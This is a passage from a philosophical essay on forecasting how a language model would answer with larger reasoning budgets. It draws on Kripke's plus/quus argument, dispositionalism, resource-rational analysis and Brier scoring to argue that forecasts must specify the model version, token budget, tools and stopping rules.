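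I think this is a good defence of idealised laws, but it makes it harder to argue that we should try to predict the capacity. Kowalenko himself grants that a law which isolates a real cause is often worse at predicting events than an equation that merely fits the data. The capacity does improve predictions once we combine it with the limits, as a physicist predicts a falling leaf's path from gravity and air resistance together. But the capacity is then one ingredient of the prediction, and we are still predicting what the system actually does.

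### Plus or quus?

There may be no fact about what an idealised system would do. The best-known argument for this doubt is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is about what people mean by their words.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She buys two textbooks, one for $68 and one for $57, and works out that she owes $125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

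$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5 to stay consistent with her past meaning. The suggestion is absurd, but her past answers can't refute it, because every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Pointing to a rule she learned doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the rule too, as the University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Kripkenstein* explain. If she learned to add by counting two heaps together, perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps.

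A natural answer is that she meant addition because she would have said 125 if someone had asked. Philosophers call this view dispositionalism, since it bases meaning on what a person is disposed to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's objections to it:

- People's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had taken them in, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers.
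- People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions fix what he means, 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it.
- A disposition concerns what someone will say, while a meaning concerns what they should say.

The last objection matters less to a forecaster, who only wants to know what the answer will be. The other two matter a good deal, because the obvious way to meet them is to idealise and say that she meant addition if she would always give the sum with a vastly larger brain, a much longer life and no lapses of attention. Kripke asks how anyone could know what such a being would say. Stipulating that she would still add assumes the fact in question. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, agrees that the account is circular if "ideal conditions" just means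 conditions in which she answers correctly, but points out that Kripke never proves that every other description of the conditions must fail.

### Replies on behalf of dispositions

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A fragile glass would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. In the same way, a person may be disposed to add numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime.

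Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could stay exactly as it is on Alpha Centauri, while the person would have to become something else. With a brain the size of the universe, she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give her the potential to be world champion now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear that the objection is that she has no such dispositions at all, not just that we don't know what they are.

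Jerry Fodor defended idealised competence by comparing it with physics. Physicists use gas laws that assume perfectly elastic molecules, even though such molecules would require a world without electrical forces and nobody knows what that world would be like. Martin Kusch objected that the ideal gas law is justified because experiments can come close to its conditions and physicists can correct it by accounting for the attraction between molecules. No experiment comes close to a person adding numbers larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

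Kowalenko takes Fodor's side. He admits that boosting one part of a machine can wreck the whole, since a car with spark plugs at a million degrees would melt. But in arithmetic, better working memory seems to improve performance without changing how people understand sums. The evidence, however, covers only the range between a child's memory and an adult's. Kowalenko replies that a law needn't describe everything else that would happen if memory became unlimited. That seems fair for a law, but someone predicting the answer a person would give with unlimited memory needs to know whether anything else would change it.

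Jared Warren tried to deal with mistakes by counting only the answers a person would stably give in the great majority of normal situations, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. His critics object that a person who meant some quus-like function, but reliably got it wrong by giving the sum, would stably give the same answers. David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because quaddition does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that Lewis's notion of naturalness for physical properties also applies to mathematical functions.

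*Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions* proposes a more modest theory. It compares Kripke's version of dispositionalism to the idea that nobody understands "prime" unless they can tell, for every number, whether it is prime. On the paper's view, understanding a word should require only simple dispositions. To understand "and", a person must be ready to infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", provided she considers the inference and has no reason against it. Because the inference is so easy, this largely avoids the problems of finite minds and mistakes. But it also drops the claim that someone who understands addition would give the right sum for enormous numbers. We could therefore use such a theory to conclude that a model has the concept of addition without learning what it would answer to a thousand-digit sum.

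### Leaving limits out of the description

*Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski and Jones, 2012) argues that the problem is that the same trait can be idealised in many ways. A person given unlimited memory in a carbon-based brain might add, while the same person given it in a silicon-based brain might quadd. To choose between these idealisations, we would already have to know which function the person meant.

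They recommend abstraction instead. Idealising a pendulum means giving it a property it lacks, such as a perfectly rigid rod. Abstracting means leaving a property out, as when a computer animation of the pendulum has no temperature. They argue that we could give a person's memory many false values, but there is only one way to give it no value. On their view, what she means depends on the dispositions that remain when we leave her memory limits out of the description.

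Podlaskowski and Jones distinguish the traits someone needs to have a disposition from those she needs to display it. For example, a computer with a good video card can run a game even if its monitor is too poor to show it. They use this distinction to answer the objection that a person with no particular amount of memory has no definite dispositions.

This may work as an account of meaning, but it is of little use for prediction, because a forecaster wants to know exactly what the monitor would show. The method also depends, as they acknowledge, on the limiting traits being irrelevant to the competence. That is doubtful for a language model's token budget. A model works out where the ball is after a long list of cup swaps partly by writing out steps, so a description that leaves out the budget may leave out part of the ability.

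### How much of this applies to language models?

Kripke's worry about enlarged brains is much weaker for a language model, because an operator can often raise the token budget and observe the result. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens doesn't change the weights. It is like removing the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking, a standard example in the literature on dispositions that Guardo also uses. The glass was already fragile when packed. Experimenters can also increase the budget in steps, something Kusch found missing in the human case.

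A forecast is also easier to defend against the sceptic than a claim about meaning. Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument to conclude that success on a finite test, even one far from the training data, can't establish that a model has learned a rule. The same is true of a person, so the argument alone doesn't justify saying that people follow rules and models don't. Barman and colleagues do see a difference, because other people continually correct a speaker, while a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments. But a forecaster doesn't have to decide what the model means by "plus", and can find out whether the forecast is right by running the model if the budget is feasible.

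Beyond the tested range, a problem like Kripke's arises again as an ordinary problem of extrapolation. Suppose accuracy rises by five points with each doubling of the budget, from 40% at 1,000 tokens to 55% at 8,000. If the trend continues, accuracy will reach 90% at 1,024,000 tokens. But the results fit equally well with a curve that rises to 55% and then stays there. Real curves often level off, as R1-32B's did on AIME problems, even though Lewis's preference for doing the same thing throughout would favour a continued rise.

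Enlarging the system may also turn it into a different one. Once the reasoning no longer fits in the context window, an engineer can train the model further to accept longer texts, have it summarise its earlier work, or let it search stored notes. Each option produces a different system, and these systems can reach different conclusions, for example when a summary omits a doubt that was in the full text. Podlaskowski and Jones's contrast between carbon and silicon brains is hypothetical, but engineers have to make this choice in practice. The theorems about unlimited written reasoning don't determine which system to choose, because they let numerical precision grow with the length of the text and so don't describe any particular model with a fixed design.

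The instruction to remove errors is ambiguous even when the computation is small enough for anyone to run. A majority vote removes random variation but can make a common error permanent, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. A model that always fails to carry will answer 28 however often we ask for 19 + 19. We could call this a slip if the model corrected itself when asked to check. If it doesn't, we can call 28 a slip only by using our own knowledge of the right answer, and the "idealised model" is then defined by an answer key, which moral dilemmas don't have.

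### Four possible targets

The alternatives are easier to compare with numbers. The table describes an imaginary model that answers 100 mathematics questions.

| Target | Result in the example | What settles a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at the deployed budget | 62 right, with one run of up to 2,000 tokens | Running the model as its users do |
| A curve over budgets | 62, 70 and 74 right, with up to 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens | Running it at each budget |
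| The best result under a stated protocol | 88 solved in ten runs of up to 32,000 tokens, with a program to check the answers | Following the protocol |
| An unlimited ideal | No number | No test that anyone can run |

A user should mainly care about the deployed budget. A customer who asks which phone plan is cheaper will get one answer from one run. If that answer is wrong, it doesn't help her that a longer run would have corrected it. If she can pay for more reasoning, she can also use the curve to estimate what the extra money would buy.

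A capability evaluator wants to know what a model could be made to do, and so needs the best result under a protocol. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that abilities that now appear only in favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so finding them early gives governments and companies time to prepare. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials.

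A best case like this one is evidence that a task is feasible, but it is weak evidence of how often a typical attempt would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting success per dollar, or pass@k, where possible. Treating the total cost as a reasoning budget can also lead an evaluator to badly overestimate how much thinking a task needed. Their experiment cost about $1,000, but developing the app took only $25 in tokens. The other 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

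The curve is the most informative target for a cognitive scientist who wants to know how the model works, because a gradual decline, a sudden collapse and a plateau suggest different mechanisms. The unlimited ideal is also useful as a standard of comparison. For example, counting a model's errors on Tower of Hanoi requires knowing what a flawless solution looks like. But that standard comes from the mathematics of the puzzle, and using it doesn't imply that the model would produce a flawless solution with unlimited resources.

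### Idealising within the limits

Resource-rational analysis offers another kind of ideal. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the approach in detail in 2020, ask what the best use of a mind's limited resources would be. The researcher describes the problem that the mind has to solve, the strategies available to it and what each one costs, and then works out which strategy is best on balance. If $H$ is the set of strategies the system can actually carry out, the prediction is

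$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\;\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result of } h] - \text{cost of } h\bigr\}.$$

Suppose the imaginary model's tokens cost one cent per thousand and each run uses its full allowance. If a right answer is worth $1, the expected net value per question is

| Tokens | Right answer worth $1 | Right answer worth $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.60 | $6.18 |
| 8,000 | $0.62 | $6.92 |
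| 32,000 | $0.42 | $7.08 |

The best budget is 8,000 tokens when a right answer is worth $1 and 32,000 when it is worth $10. In the first case, stopping at 8,000 tokens is the best the model can do once cost is counted, so it isn't a failure that hides a better capacity, even though the model would get more answers right with 32,000. The approach also predicts that a system which uses its resources well will reason for longer when more is at stake, which experiments can test.

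Resource-rational prediction is still an idealisation, since it assumes that the system makes the best use of its limited resources. Models often don't. For example, gpt-oss-120b reasoned less and did worse after being given an irrelevant extract from Shakespeare. A resource-rational prediction would have missed this unless the researcher had reason to think the extract made reasoning require more resources.

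The main objection to the approach is that a researcher who chooses the costs and available strategies after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The remedy is to measure the costs separately and fix them before the test. This is easier for a language model than for a person, because tokens have a price and take a measurable time to produce. But the price the operator pays may not be the cost that shaped the model's habits in training. A company that rewarded short answers during training might produce a model that stops early however much the user is willing to pay.

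### What a scorable forecast has to specify

"With more time, the model would choose B" is too vague to score. A forecaster has to give enough detail for two people who disagree to run the same test and accept the same result:

- **The model version.** Companies update models under the same name, and a forecast about one version isn't refuted by the behaviour of the next.
- **The budget.** This should be a cap on tokens, not an effort setting, with a statement of whether it includes text that the model reads.
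- **The tools.** The forecast should list whatever the model may use, such as web search or a way to run code.
- **The rule for combining runs.** The answer may come from one run, a majority vote or the best of several.
- **The stopping rule.** Someone who watches the model change its mind and stops when it agrees with the forecast can make the forecast come true.

The specification should also include the exact wording of the question, particularly for moral dilemmas, where a new point of view can change the verdict. For open-ended answers, the forecaster has to say who will decide whether the model's answer counts as B.

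With these details fixed, anyone can score a forecast given as a probability. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the model answers B and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is $f$ and the model actually answers B with probability $p$, the expected score for a single run is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

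In the example used to introduce the forecasting gap, the model predicted B with probability 0.5, and its long runs gave B with probability 0.8. The expected score is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The 0.09 is the square of the forecasting gap, and the 0.16 comes from variation between runs, which no forecaster could have avoided. A forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. A single run isn't enough to separate the two parts of the score, so measuring the forecasting gap requires repeating the run many times.

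### How an unspecified ideal excuses every miss

Suppose someone predicts that a model would conclude, on full reflection, that a nurse may not lie to a dying patient. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the model answers that she may. The forecaster says it needed longer. With 64,000 tokens it gives the same answer, and the forecaster says the wording misled it. Most of a hundred runs give that answer too, and the forecaster blames a bias from training that true reflection would have removed. Then a reworded prompt produces the predicted answer, and the forecaster claims success. Each excuse might be correct, but no answer from the model could have counted against the forecast.

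*Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions* describes a similar dilemma in the debate about meaning. A dispositionalist can list every circumstance that might interfere with the disposition, but critics say the list would never end. She can instead add a general clause such as "in ideal circumstances", but that clause is hard to spell out without making the claim false or trivial. The paper argues that the list is shorter than the critics think, at least for a simple concept like "and". A considered moral judgment is a much harder case, because the circumstances that might interfere include every argument the model hasn't yet thought of.

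The mathematics has the same difficulty. One way to make "full reflection" precise is to say that the probability of B approaches 1 as the budget grows without bound:

$$\lim_{b\to\infty} p(\mathrm{B} \mid q, b) = 1.$$

A limit doesn't depend on any finite part of the sequence, so the answers a model gives at the budgets people test can neither prove nor disprove a claim about its answer in the limit. Even if the model answered A at every budget anyone ever tried, it could still settle on B at larger ones.

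A forecast that a model will change its answer can be proved wrong only if the forecaster specifies how many tokens the change will take. For example, one could predict that a named version of the model, without tools and with a stated prompt, will answer B in at least 90 of 100 runs of up to 64,000 tokens. Each run ends when the model stops or reaches the cap, and the software then forces an answer. If the model answers B in only 40 runs, the forecast was wrong. The forecaster may still believe that the model would answer B with a million tokens, but that is a new forecast and needs its own test.
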